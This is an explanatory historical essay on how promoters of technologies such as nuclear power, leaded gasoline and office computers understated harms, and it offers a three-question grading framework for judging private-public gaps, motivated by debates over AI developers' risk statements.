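# How promoters of new technologies have understated harm, and how to read AI developers' risk statements

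## What strategic understatement is and what would prove it

In 1964 and 1965, scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory calculated for the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) that the worst accident they could imagine at a large nuclear reactor might spread radioactivity over an area the size of Pennsylvania and do $17 billion of damage. When David Pesonen, who had led a campaign against a reactor at Bodega Bay in California, pressed the AEC for the study, Commissioner John Palfrey told him that "no new report is in existence or contemplated". Walker (1992), in *Containing the Atom*, reconstructs the episode from AEC records.

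Strategic understatement means publicly describing a harm as smaller or less likely than one privately believes, in order to influence how others react. It is one possible explanation for a private-public gap, which is a difference between a promoter's internal records about a harm and its public statements at the same time. A promoter is a person, company or agency that develops, sells or officially advances a technology. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) qualifies because the law gave it the job of encouraging civilian nuclear power as well as regulating it. Historians have looked for strategic understatement in industries from leaded gasoline to cigarettes, and the question has come up again with artificial intelligence, whose developers are accused both of playing risk down and of playing it up.

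Like the usual definition of a lie, the definition of strategic understatement depends on what the speaker believes and intends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as making a statement one believes false to another person, intending that person to believe it. Strategic understatement is broader because a promoter can also mislead with true statements, which philosophers call paltering. In the encyclopedia's example, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend this week, and she answers that he has been ill with mononucleosis for two weeks. That is true, but she had a date with him the night before.

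The AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, came close to this in June 1965, when he wrote to the congressional committee that oversaw the agency. He said the consequences of an accident could be "substantially more" than a 1957 study had shown. That study had put the worst case at 3,400 deaths and $7 billion of damage. Seaborg's letter gave no new figures, although the Brookhaven team had produced one estimate of 45,000 deaths before it decided to leave casualty figures out. Walker judges that the letter summarised the conclusions accurately, if delicately, while deliberately obscuring the work behind them.

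### Error, silence, doubt and salesmanship

A sincere error is a reassurance that the speaker believed but that proved wrong. British governments spent years reassuring the public about BSE, or mad cow disease. In March 1996 the government had to announce that the disease had probably passed to humans, and the public felt betrayed. The BSE Inquiry (2000), the official investigation, found that the government "did not lie to the public about BSE", because it had believed the risk to people was remote.

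When estimates are repeatedly wrong in the same direction, people may suspect that the errors were deliberate. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, studied 258 transport projects worth $90 billion and found that the cost estimates behind the decisions to build were systematically misleading. In their view, error could not explain this, and "strategic misrepresentation, i.e., lying" was a better explanation. Random mistakes would fall on both sides of the true cost, but optimistic people also err in one direction. The *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) distinguishes optimism bias, a form of self-deception, from deliberate misrepresentation, and says optimism is likely to explain less where political pressure is high. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) says deliberate misstatement probably dominates on large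 projects that top managers watch closely, though self-deception is likely to be present too. High stakes therefore make deception more likely in a given case, but proving it requires evidence of what the speaker believed.

Silence is hard to classify because there is no statement to compare with what the promoter believed. In a presentation on reforming its nuclear business after the Fukushima accident, the Japanese utility TEPCO (2012) listed, among the reasons for its poor preparation, a fear that disclosing tsunami risk studies would lead to an immediate plant shutdown. Keeping such a study private is withholding. It would become understatement if the company then assured its neighbours that flooding posed no danger and didn't mention the study.

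Manufactured doubt means paying for or publicising research and experts so that an established harm appears unsettled. *Distract, delay, disrupt* (2019) examines five cases, among them coal dust and black lung, the herbicide atrazine, and sugar and heart disease. The best-known case is tobacco. In 1954 the heads of the largest US cigarette companies and the public relations man John W. Hill set up a research committee. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* recounts that Hill had convinced them to support science rather than shun it, and to use it to sow doubt. A tobacco executive wrote "Doubt is our product", which Project Syndicate's *Manufacturing Scientific Uncertainty* treats as the perfect slogan for the campaign. Manufactured doubt differs from understatement, which misreports the promoter's own belief, because it aims to change what outsiders think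 the evidence shows. A company can pay for it without ever stating a view of its own.

Ordinary sales optimism is about benefits. In a 1971 book, Seaborg and the writer William Corliss promised that nuclear power would soon be "so cheap and so abundant" that it would speed the development of poor countries. Walker presents this as a long-held conviction among nuclear proponents. Such a promise can be badly wrong, or even dishonest, without making any harm look smaller than the speaker thinks it is.

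### Why a promoter might say less

Backlash is the public opposition, regulation, lawsuits or lost customers that a promoter expects if a harm becomes widely known. Stanley Szawlewicz, an official in the AEC division responsible for developing civilian reactors, feared backlash while the Brookhaven study was under way. He warned colleagues in writing that "reactor siting antagonists, including the coal lobby" would ignore anything the agency said about how improbable the worst case was.

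Other motives can produce the same reassuring sentence:

- Fear of liability is the worry that an admission will serve as evidence in court, whether or not the wider public ever takes an interest.
- Protection of sales needs no hostile public either, only customers who might buy less.
- Secrecy towards competitors can lead a firm to hold back safety tests because the results would reveal how its product works.
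- Worry about public panic is the belief that people will overreact to the truth and do themselves harm. A promoter with this motive may think the deception a public service. *Noble lie* is the term for that in political theory, as *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) notes.

These overlap. A boycott is backlash that also costs sales, and a lawsuit that follows a newspaper story is backlash too. The useful distinction is whether the promoter feared how people would react once they learned of the harm.

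TEPCO's presentation gives six underlying reasons why the company's measures against severe accidents fell short. They are complacency about how unlikely such accidents were, concern that admitting the need for new measures would bring litigation, concern about public anxiety and the momentum it might give to anti-nuclear movements, a "latent fear" that plants would have to shut until the measures were in place, paperwork, and slow execution. The list therefore includes fears of liability and backlash as well as plain neglect. It also includes a concern tied to revenue, since a plant that has shut down sells no electricity. The list does not weight the reasons or identify who held which fear, and the lawyers may have worried about one thing and the plant managers about another.

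A promoter explaining its past statements also has some choice about which motive to give, and preventing panic sounds better than protecting revenue. The Los Angeles Times' *Britain Minimized 'Mad Cow' Illness, Report Says* reported that the government gave reassurances about BSE both to prevent consumer panic and to protect beef exports.

When documents don't distinguish between possible motives for withholding information, who was kept uninformed sometimes can, because each motive implies withholding it from different people. A firm guarding a trade secret hides its results from the rest of its industry. The AEC showed its drafts to a reactor safety committee of the Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry body, but kept them from the public, so trade secrecy can hardly have been the reason. In the BSE case, the Inquiry found that nobody had told even the people who had to carry out and enforce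 the precautions that there might be a risk to humans. Fear of panic explains keeping this from shoppers much better than it explains keeping it from the people responsible for the precautions.

### Three questions and three grades

Three questions make cases as different as a fuel additive and a social network comparable:

1. What did the promoter know or suspect at the time?
2. What did it say publicly?
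3. Does a record from the time give fear of backlash as a reason?

Each answer earns a grade according to the evidence behind it.

| Question | Documented | Inferred | Not shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge or suspicion | An internal study, memo or minute from the time describes the harm, and it reached people who shaped the public line | Later testimony, or proof that the promoter's specialists followed research that described the harm | No such evidence |
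| Public statement | The dated text, recording or transcript | Someone else's report or recollection of the statement | No statement about the harm |
| Fear of backlash | Someone with a part in the decision gave it, at the time, as a reason to say less | An admission after the event, or conduct that other motives explain poorly | No evidence, or evidence that fits another motive equally well |

The first question is harder to answer for an organisation than for a person. TEPCO's slides mention a trial calculation of a 15.7-metre tsunami. They also describe an assessor within the company who thought its working figure of 5.7 metres was cautious, because it was nearly double the highest wave on record, 3.1 metres. A calculation in one department proves that somebody suspected the danger, so the top grade requires evidence that the calculation reached the people who spoke for the company.

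Answering the third question requires a record from the time, because people explain themselves differently after a disaster. TEPCO published its list in October 2012, nineteen months after the accident. The admission was damaging, and Deutsche Welle reported it as a turnaround from earlier claims that nobody could have prepared for the tsunami, so it deserves some belief. But a company promising reform also has reason to admit to faults of attitude that it can then say it will correct. On fear of backlash, this evidence supports a grade of "inferred". Szawlewicz's warning supports a grade of "documented" for Szawlewicz. Extending that grade to the AEC as a whole requires evidence that the commissioners thought as he did, and Walker reports that they too feared the projections would seriously slow the growth of nuclear power.

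A case can have strong evidence on the first two questions and none on the third. Rahmstorf, Supran and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, found that most of the oil company's internal projections accurately forecast the warming that followed, and that by the 1980s it knew how much warming its products were likely to cause. In public, the company exaggerated the uncertainties and feigned ignorance, according to Geoffrey Supran in the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023). The gap between what the company knew and what it said was wide, but the projections don't show why it contradicted them in public, so its motive needs separate evidence.

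The BSE Inquiry found that the government was preoccupied with preventing an alarmist over-reaction, which is close to a fear of backlash. But it also found that ministers and officials believed the risk was remote. This was therefore not strategic understatement, which requires speakers to believe a risk is greater than they say.

A grade of "not shown" means that the evidence is insufficient, so it doesn't clear the company. A company whose files no court has opened will tend to get this grade however it behaved. This is one source of selection bias, the distortion that arises when the cases available for study differ from the rest.

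### Why hindsight misleads

The test is what the speaker believed, so later events cannot settle it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses an example from Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*. A prisoner who believes his comrade is hiding with cousins tries to mislead his interrogators by telling them the man is in the cemetery. The comrade happens to be there, and they arrest him. Under the traditional definition of lying, the prisoner lied even though his statement was true. By the same reasoning, a manufacturer that privately expects a product to injure people but publicly calls it safe has understated the harm, even if the product turns out to be harmless. A manufacturer that mistakenly believed its product was safe has not understated the harm in this sense.

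People who know how events turned out find it hard to judge what anyone could have known beforehand. Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, gave students short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Some students first read that one of the four had happened. In all 24 comparisons, students who had read of an outcome rated it likelier than those who had not. The average difference was 10.8 percentage points, which roughly doubled the outcome's apparent odds.

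The outcome students were told also changed how relevant they found the evidence. Those told of a British victory rated the remark that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" 5.78 out of 7 for relevance, while those told of a Gurka victory rated it 4.11. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they did not know the outcome, and they still overestimated what they would have known.

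Attempts to replicate the work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one success, in 2021, and two failures, one of them in 2025, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The danger of misreading old files does not depend much on that size, because a memo that gives a risk one paragraph in forty looks like a clear warning once the risk has come true. The best protection is to read the memo alongside other records of the same date, including those whose writers saw no problem.

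### When a promoter gains from danger

A promoter may also gain by making a technology sound more dangerous than the promoter believes it is. Alarm can bring in public money or justify rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to meet. Proving exaggeration takes the same evidence as proving understatement, except that the private belief must be milder than the public claim. A speaker's incentives affect how likely either kind of statement is to be misleading, and a speaker can have reasons to exaggerate and to understate at the same time.

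The AEC had reasons to want both a high and a low estimate of accident damage. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the government provided reactor owners with $500 million of accident cover on top of what private insurers offered. The agency's power to extend that cover to new plants was due to lapse in 1967, and it wanted the law renewed. If the Brookhaven scientists had assumed that a reactor's containment would work as designed, their estimate of the damage outside the plant would have been so low that the law looked unnecessary. The agency therefore needed a severe worst case to show Congress, but it dreaded its opponents using the same worst case. Nothing in Walker's account suggests that anyone inflated the figures.

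Clifford Beck, who led the study for the AEC, proposed a summary saying that the consequences would be worse than the 1957 study had shown, without saying how much worse. Palfrey at first objected. The agency was then considering reactors in cities, and in March 1965 he told his fellow commissioners that they were treating the risk as "small enough to impose on large populations" but too large for the manufacturers to bear. He urged them to publish. Three months later Seaborg sent his two-page letter. In it he supported the renewal by conceding that an accident could be worse than the 1957 study had shown, but he gave no new number that the agency's critics could quote.

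## Leaded gasoline, 1921 to 2021

A gasoline engine gets more work out of its fuel if it compresses the mixture of fuel and air more before the spark. In the 1910s engineers could raise compression only so far before the engine began to knock, meaning that the mixture detonated instead of burning smoothly. Knock made a hammering noise, wasted heat and could damage the engine. Charles Kettering, who ran research at General Motors (GM), said the mixture burned at sixty to seventy times its normal speed when this happened, according to the US Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925). His assistant Thomas Midgley spent years looking for an additive that would prevent knock. Iodine worked at about 3 per cent of the fuel, but it was too scarce. On 9 December 1921 the GM laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, tried tetraethyl lead, a liquid lead compound that dissolves in gasoline, and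 found that one part in about 1,300 stopped the knock.

Doctors already knew that lead was poisonous and built up in the body. *Ethyl* (Kovarik, 2005) traces the warnings back to the Roman engineer Vitruvius. The American physician Alice Hamilton was already known for a study of Illinois workplaces that found more than 500 cases of lead poisoning. Tetraethyl lead added two dangers. The concentrated liquid gave off vapour and soaked through skin, which threatened the people who made and mixed it. Engines burning the diluted fuel released lead in their exhaust, which threatened anyone who spent time near traffic. GM knew far more about the danger to workers handling the liquid than about the danger from exhaust.

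### Warnings before the first sale

In October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the Public Health Service of "a serious menace to the public health". He reported several very serious poisonings in early production and expected lead dust to hang low over busy streets. The service considered running experiments, but the director of the division that would have run them objected that they might take a year and recommended relying on industry for data. Rosner and Markowitz, in *A 'Gift of God'?*, reconstruct the exchange from government archives.

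In December 1922 the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, asked the chairman of DuPont, the chemical company that owned part of GM and would make the additive, whether anyone had considered public health. Midgley replied that the question had received "very serious consideration", although "no actual experimental data has been taken". He was still confident that the average street would have too little lead to detect. Leaded gasoline went on sale on 1 February 1923.

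LibreTexts' *Tetraethyllead* quotes private letters in which Midgley was franker. He told a chemist at Cornell that men who worked with the compound for a year might get a slight case of painter's colic, the stomach pain of lead poisoning. "This is nothing to worry about as several of our boys have it," he added. Midgley then fell ill with lead poisoning himself. While recovering in Miami, he wrote to an oil industry engineer that poisoning of the public was "almost impossible" and that the exhaust held too little lead to worry about. But he said nobody knew what "legislation might come into existence fostered by competition and fanatical health cranks".

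The Miami letter records a fear of regulation. It is also evidence that Midgley believed his reassurances about exhaust, even though he had no measurements to support them. He had little reason to mislead the recipient, an engineer in the trade.

### A trade name and a quiet study

Kettering called the product "Ethyl". Kovarik points out that the name caused confusion with ethyl alcohol, a rival additive. The name also left out the word "lead", as did a 1927 advertisement in *Life* magazine, which referred only to a "chemical ingredient".

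GM expected the public to distrust a safety study of its own, so it paid the US Bureau of Mines to test the exhaust on animals. Under the agreement of September 1923, the bureau would not issue its usual press and progress reports. A bureau official recorded that GM wanted this because newspapers were "apt to give scare headlines and false impressions" before anyone knew the results.

In November the bureau's chief chemist, S. C. Lind, objected to using the trade name in official letters. He wrote that GM was "not particularly desirous of having the name 'lead' appear" and doubted that a government bureau should go along with this. The laboratory superintendent replied that his staff were leaving out the word "lead" on purpose. He said the omission would help if news of the study leaked, because the word tended to prejudice people against the product.

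In June 1924 GM won the right to see manuscripts before publication for "comment and criticism". Two months later the new Ethyl Corporation, a joint venture of GM and Standard Oil of New Jersey, asked for "approval" as well, and the bureau agreed, which gave the company a veto over publication.

GM's side stayed silent about the bureau's study only while it suited them, though a careful scientist might also ask for silence until the results were in. In July 1924, before the bureau had published anything, Graham Edgar, a GM research director, told the American Medical Association that the bureau would find "no danger of acquiring lead poisoning" even from prolonged exposure to exhaust.

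### Bayway

By then workers had died at GM's plant in Dayton and at DuPont's in Deepwater, New Jersey. In late October 1924 men at Standard Oil's new plant at Bayway, New Jersey, began to hallucinate and turn violent. Rosner and Markowitz report that five of the 49 workers died and 35 became severely ill in five days. Kovarik counts seven deaths at the plant.

A supervisor told reporters, "These men probably went insane because they worked too hard." The company doctor suggested that "nothing ought to be said about this matter in the public interest". On 30 October, Midgley told a press conference that the men had failed to follow instructions. He washed his hands in tetraethyl lead in front of the reporters and said he could do so every day without risk. When they asked about Dayton, he admitted that two men had died there.

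The chairman of the companies' medical committee said Standard had spared no expense on safety. But DuPont engineers who visited Bayway that September found the precautions "grossly inadequate", according to a confidential DuPont report that Kovarik cites. DuPont wrote the report in 1936 and had reason to blame its partner, so the earlier deaths are better evidence. They had already shown the companies that the concentrate could kill.

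The Bureau of Mines released its findings the day after the fifth death. The report's title, *Exhaust Gases From Engines Using Ethyl Gasoline* (Sayers, Fieldner and colleagues, 1924), used the fuel's trade name, and the bureau called the danger of lead building up in streets "seemingly remote". Critics noted that the investigators had ventilated the animals' cages well and not let lead dust collect. Hamilton warned Cumming that GM's funding would always cast doubt on a reassuring result. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned the fuel, and Ethyl suspended sales on 5 May 1925.

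### The conference of May 1925

Cumming had called a conference for 20 May in Washington. Kettering opened the companies' case with engine efficiency. He said Americans would burn 12 billion gallons of gasoline that year and 15 billion the next, and that high-compression engines could get at least 50 per cent more out of each gallon. He did not discuss health in his address. A DuPont manager acknowledged deaths in manufacturing but said the company now knew how to make the additive safely. Robert Kehoe, a Cincinnati physiologist who had been examining the Dayton workers, reported symptoms in 18 of about 100 men since the previous August. David Edsall of Harvard called that a high rate for any lead trade.

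Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, estimated how much lead people in the street would inhale. He had measured carbon monoxide in New York traffic at about 1 part in 10,000, and he calculated that engines would emit 1.4 milligrams of lead with each litre of carbon monoxide. Someone breathing 4,000 to 5,000 litres of air over ten hours would inhale about half a litre of carbon monoxide and roughly half a milligram of lead. Henderson cited an estimate that 1 milligram a day would almost certainly cause poisoning. His own estimate assumed that all the lead left the engine, and he said it would be lower if some stuck in the muffler.

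Hamilton objected that no precautions could work on this scale. A factory owner could control conditions inside a factory, she said, "but how are you going to control the whole country?" She knew of no lead trade that anyone had made entirely safe. She asked the chemists to look for a substitute and cited a precedent from wartime Britain. In 1916, the British were coating their fighter planes with a solvent that poisoned the workers, and after 12 deaths British chemists found a replacement.

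Frank Howard of Standard Oil, who spoke for Ethyl, called the additive an "apparent gift of God". He argued that civilisation depended on oil, that the additive was a certain means of saving oil, and that the companies could not abandon it "merely because of our fears". Grace Burnham of the Workers' Health Bureau, a labour organisation, answered that it "was not a gift of God when those 11 men were killed".

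Kehoe stated the rule that the industry would follow for forty years. If anyone showed "an actual hazard" to the public, the companies would stop selling leaded gasoline "from that moment", but they would not abandon it because of opinions. Joseph Aub of Harvard calculated that treating all the country's gasoline would scatter 50,000 tons of lead a year, and he wanted proof first that this was not poisonous. When a poison acts slowly, Kehoe's rule allows sales to continue through all the years before the harm appears.

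The conference endorsed the halt in sales and asked Cumming to appoint seven experts, who would use only public money and report by January if possible.

### What the committee could find in seven months

The committee's report, *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (US Public Health Service, 1926), covers 252 men, most of them in Dayton and Cincinnati, where some drivers had used leaded gasoline since 1923. The doctors and chemists who examined the men did not know which group each man belonged to. They looked for physical symptoms, lead in the faeces and stippled red blood cells, a sign that the body has absorbed lead.

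| Group | Men | Exposure | Lead in faeces |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 | Drivers using ordinary gasoline | Small amounts |
| B | 77 | Drivers using leaded gasoline | Practically the same as A |
| C | 21 | Garage and filling-station workers, ordinary gasoline | Slightly more than A and B |
| D | 57 | Garage and filling-station workers, leaded gasoline | More than C; 15 per cent of men above 0.3 mg per gram of ash |
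| E | 61 | Workers in two plants with known lead dust | Over 80 per cent of men above 0.3 mg per gram of ash |

The blood samples followed the same pattern. No driver or garage worker showed clear signs of lead poisoning, and the committee saw "at present no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded gasoline if proper regulations controlled it. It noted that the groups were small, that the typical exposure was about two years, and that longer experience might show that even slight storage of lead led to poisoning or chronic disease. The committee said that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse" and urged the Surgeon General to ask Congress for money to continue it.

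The companies had not packed this committee with allies. One member, Edsall, had told the conference that he thought the hazard a noteworthy one, and Kovarik lists another, Reid Hunt, among the scientists who had privately warned GM before sales began. The committee's conclusion fits its data, but a study of grown men over two years had little chance of detecting a slow poison and could not show the effects on children.

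### Two explanations

Rosner and Markowitz argue that the health scientists could not separate their science from the demands of an economy built around the car. Their best evidence is a letter by Emery Hayhurst of the Ohio health department, who was secretly a consultant to Ethyl. Six days before the conference, he wrote that he could "quite agree" with a colleague who wanted lead kept out of the human body, but that "human progress cannot go on under such restrictions". At the conference, he argued that any poisonings should already have come to light during 27 months of sales. Frederick Flinn of Columbia University, who studied the question for Ethyl, wrote in confidence that he was "convinced that there is some hazard".

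Kovarik (1994), in *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead*, argues that historians, including Rosner and Markowitz, wrongly assumed that cars needed lead. He draws on GM files that became available in 1991. In April 1925, Midgley told chemists that tetraethyl lead was "the only material available" to prevent knock. Yet he had described alcohol and benzene as known remedies in a 1922 paper, and he and Kettering had patented a fuel that was half benzene. A few months later, Howard wrote to Kettering that benzene blends were "equal or superior" to Ethyl at preventing knock.

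Lead's advantage was its price. Alcohol or benzene had to make up 10 to 50 per cent of the fuel, but a penny's worth of lead treated a gallon. In 1923 Midgley expected a profit of 3 cents a gallon, or about $36 million a year.

Kovarik is right about Midgley's claim, which Midgley must have known was false. Kovarik's case against Kettering is weaker. Kettering told the conference that alcohols and benzene-like compounds allowed high compression without knock, but said the industry could not get the same result with the bulk of its gasoline, which was at least an argument about supply. The two explanations are also compatible. Rosner and Markowitz explain why the health scientists were willing to give way, and the companies' claim that there was no substitute made it easier for them to give way. The full story may never be known, because Kettering's and Midgley's laboratory notebooks and GM's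 reports on worker health are missing from the archives.

### Kehoe's rule and Patterson's measurements

The government did not continue the research. Kehoe wrote in 1928 that the studies should continue "at the expense of the industry most concerned", under the Public Health Service's supervision, since the committee had found no immediate danger. He became Ethyl's medical director while also running a university laboratory named after Kettering. Critics had to prove harm, but for decades the industry employed almost everyone doing research that could prove it. Cigarette makers later made industry-funded research a method of public relations.

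Kehoe taught that lead in the body was natural, that the body could cope with it, that it was harmless below a threshold, and that the public was far below that threshold. He set the threshold at 80 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood for adults and 60 for children. Doctors used those figures to diagnose lead poisoning until 1980.

At the 1925 conference, Aub and Edsall had questioned Kehoe's comparison group. Kehoe had tested men in Columbus, Ohio, where nobody sold leaded gasoline, and had found just as much lead in them as in exposed workers. He took this to mean that the exposed workers' levels were of no particular importance. Aub, who had analysed bone from 26 amputations and found no lead in ten of them, disagreed. Edsall thought Kehoe's tests must contain a technical error or that Kehoe had overlooked some exposure.

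Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, settled the point forty years later. He was trying to date the Earth from the lead in meteorites, but lead from the air, the water and even his own hair kept contaminating his samples. Once he learned to keep it out, he saw that earlier researchers had mistaken typical modern lead levels for natural ones. In 1965 he reported that the air of the northern hemisphere held 1,000 times its natural amount of lead. Kehoe's comparison groups had therefore been contaminated too, so their similarity to exposed people was no evidence of safety.

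Kehoe reviewed the paper before publication and called Patterson "woefully ignorant", but recommended printing it so that others could demolish it. Both men testified at Senate hearings in 1966. Patterson lost his research funding and nearly lost his job, but other sponsors came forward. Cores of Arctic ice and deep-sea sediment confirmed his findings.

### The end of leaded gasoline, and of Ethyl's credibility

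A US court upheld federal limits on leaded gasoline in 1976, and the fuel was off the American market by 1986. Europe had banned it by 2000. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. Only the factory deaths are easy to count, and Kovarik puts them at 17 or more in *The Ethyl conflict & the media*. Most of the other harm was to children, who took in lead slowly and without obvious symptoms.

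Ethyl and its scientists lost credibility twice. Reporters doubted Midgley's account within days of the Bayway deaths, and cities and states banned the product. The 1926 report ended that crisis, and between 1930 and 1976 about 90 per cent of US gasoline contained lead. Kehoe was still a star witness in 1966. The second, lasting loss of credibility came after Patterson's paper. GM and Standard Oil had already sold Ethyl in 1962, after decades of profit. People had forgotten the first dispute so completely that, according to Kovarik, none of the lawyers in the 1974 leaded gasoline lawsuits knew about it.

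### Grades

| Question | Danger to workers | Danger to the public from exhaust |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge or suspicion | Documented | Inferred |
| Public statement | Documented | Documented |
| Fear of backlash | Inferred | Documented |

The deaths at Dayton and Midgley's letter about painter's colic show that he knew lead endangered workers, yet the conference transcript records that he blamed the "carelessness of the men". He was strategically understating the harm. The evidence of motive is weaker. Kettering recalled only years later that the directors had been "very much afraid", and a fear of lawsuits would explain the company doctor's plea for silence just as well.

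Records show that GM worried about "scare headlines" and feared a backlash over leaded exhaust. Outside scientists had warned Midgley and Kettering, and two scientists who worked for Ethyl had private doubts. But the one private statement by a company leader, Midgley's letter from Miami, agrees with what he said in public. GM restricted what the public could learn about the exhaust, but nobody has shown that its leaders thought it was dangerous.

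## Automation and computers, 1930 to 1966

Technological unemployment is the loss of jobs to machines. It is harder to trace than lead in the blood, because a factory that employs fewer people after buying a machine may also be losing orders. From the 1930s to the 1960s, American manufacturers, scientists and computer companies assured the public that machines created more jobs than they destroyed. They were largely right about total employment, but they often did not say who would be harmed.

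### The jobs campaign of the 1930s

Kevles's *Physicists and the revolt against science in the 1930's* describes how many Americans blamed machines for the unemployment that followed the stock market crash of 1929. The economic critic Stuart Chase said talking pictures had put ten thousand cinema musicians out of work. William Green, president of the American Federation of Labor, said workers displaced in the 1920s had found jobs in new industries, but that there were now no new industries to absorb those losing their jobs. In 1933 a committee appointed by President Hoover warned of "grave maladjustments" unless social invention sped up or mechanical invention slowed down. Religious writers and others revived a proposal for a moratorium on scientific research.

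This alarmed the people who ran research. In 1933 Frank Jewett, the head of Bell Labs, dedicated the Hall of Science at the Chicago World's Fair. In his speech, quoted in Physics Today's *Physics in the Great Depression* (2015), he complained of "a senseless fear of science" and mentioned calls for a pause in research and for "mandatory legislation" to stop existing technology from spreading. Bell Labs belonged to the telephone company AT&T, which was then converting its exchanges to dial telephones. Critics said the change was putting thousands of operators out of work.

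Bix (2000), in *Inventing Ourselves Out of Jobs?*, describes how company leaders and prominent scientists and engineers defended machines in advertisements, articles, speeches and World's Fair exhibits. Her chapter on the business community's defence is titled "The machine has been libeled".

According to Time, Edsel Ford, president of the Ford Motor Company, told a congressional inquiry in 1940 that three million men made, sold and serviced cars because machinery had brought the price down. He added that a machine created work before it produced anything. Building one $115,000 machine for stamping hub caps had taken 16,428 man-days, or roughly a year's work for 65 people. The net effect on jobs also depends on how much labour the machine saves in each year of use, and on how many more cars people buy at the lower price. Ford had a specific reason to defend machinery, because the inquiry's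 chairman, Senator Joseph O'Mahoney of Wyoming, had introduced a bill to tax employers who made a "more than average" use of it.

Karl Compton, the president of MIT, was more careful in 1938, calling technological unemployment a myth for industry as a whole but acknowledging that it could be painful for individual workers. Compton also had an interest in the question. In 1933 he had asked for $16 million of public works money to restore research budgets and employ jobless scientists, according to MIT Technology Review's *A Hard Sell* (2009). The government refused because it had no legal authority to spend the money that way. His admission about individual workers did not help the case for research funding, which is a reason to think it was sincere.

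### The hearings of 1955

By the 1950s most Americans who wanted work had it, and the worry had moved to "automation", a word not yet in standard dictionaries. One witness before Congress defined it as the automatic handling of parts between stages of production. Others used it for computers and for any machine that corrected its own errors through feedback.

Some of the earliest warnings came from scientists who helped develop the technology. Norbert Wiener was an MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In 1949 he wrote to the union leader Walter Reuther, warning that automatic factories would cause disastrous unemployment under the existing industrial system.

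Reuther took his warning to Congress in October 1955. Time's *Automation* reported his example of an engine-block line on which 41 workers did a job that had once required 117. He foresaw "mass unemployment" if the government did not plan. Benjamin Fairless of U.S. Steel called such warnings "vicious propaganda" and a "miserable fraud". He calculated that a 1955 car built with the tools of 1908 would cost more than $65,000, and asked how many jobs Detroit would then have.

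The hearings were calmer. Over nine days a subcommittee heard from union leaders, economists and the heads of companies including General Electric and Studebaker-Packard. O'Mahoney, who had wanted to tax machinery, was a member. According to the Joint Committee on the Economic Report's *Automation and Technological Change* (1955), no witness, including those from the unions, opposed automation. But the subcommittee admitted that it had passed over differences of emphasis to present as much agreement as it could.

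In its report, the subcommittee accepted much of industry's case. Electronics firms were hiring, and factories could not make some products, such as polyethylene, without automatic processes. The subcommittee was more impressed by the jobs that grew up around a new product. Automation might eliminate jobs in a car factory, but the country had enormous numbers of garage mechanics, salesmen and service-station operators whose work depended on cheap cars.

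The report also qualified that case. It said new industries were likely to be highly automated, so it would be "unwise" to assume that they could employ everyone whom machines displaced elsewhere. High employment was making the adjustment easier, but a recession could change that, since the workforce was growing by more than 750,000 people a year. The report said that "no one dare overlook or deny" that many individuals would suffer hardship. It singled out middle-aged workers whose skills might become obsolete overnight, and said they had every right to expect help with retraining or moving.

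This was a public document, so no company could have kept the danger to older workers secret, but companies could choose what to emphasise. General Electric publicised the testimony of its president, Ralph Cordiner, to its own staff in *The Monogram* (1955), under the heading "The What, Why, and How of Automation". Some people in the computer trade were more willing to discuss the problem. *Computers and Automation* (May 1955), a magazine edited by the computer consultant Edmund Berkeley, asked how a man should earn his living "if a machine takes his job away". It also gave space to the car workers' union's report on automation.

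### The electronic brain

Berkeley had helped create the image the computer industry now wanted to shed. In 1949 he published *Giant Brains; or, Machines That Think*, the first popular book about electronic computers. Ensmenger (2010), in *The Cosa Nostra of the Data Processing Industry*, gives examples of the idea in the press. *Collier's* asked "Can a Mechanical Brain Replace You?", and *Fortune* wrote that "office robots" were poised to "eliminate the human element".

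From the early 1950s IBM, the largest computer manufacturer, tried to reassure the public about computers. In 1957 it helped to sponsor *Desk Set*, a romantic comedy in which Spencer Tracy plays an efficiency expert who installs a computer in a broadcaster's reference library. The librarians, led by Katharine Hepburn, suspect that he wants to replace them, but he doesn't, and the computer turns out to be limited. It malfunctions when a technician mistypes "Corfu" as "Curfew", and someone repairs it with a bobby pin. IBM lent the equipment and trained the operators, and the credits acknowledged its help.

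Ensmenger calls the film "an unalloyed triumph" for IBM's public relations. He also notes that it mentions a second computer in the payroll department but doesn't show what happened to the payroll clerks. The film reassured skilled librarians, whose jobs were harder to automate than routine clerical work.

Penn State's *Attack of the Giant Brains* describes research by the historian Charles Yood, who found boxes in IBM's archives filled with cartoons, articles and press releases about the fear of computers. Yood says the business-machine industry had to launch a full-scale public relations campaign, including testimony to Congress, to counter the belief that electronic brains destroyed jobs. In one cartoon from the period, a boss tells an employee that the company doesn't pay him to think because it has an electronic brain for that.

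Someone who denied that a computer was a brain, such as an IBM salesman, could be sincere, because people disagreed about what thinking meant. *Conjoined Twins*, in Communications of the ACM, explains that Berkeley counted any machine that handled and transferred information flexibly as a mechanical brain. The researchers who founded artificial intelligence in 1955 and 1956 used a narrower standard, which counted proving a theorem as thinking but not processing a payroll.

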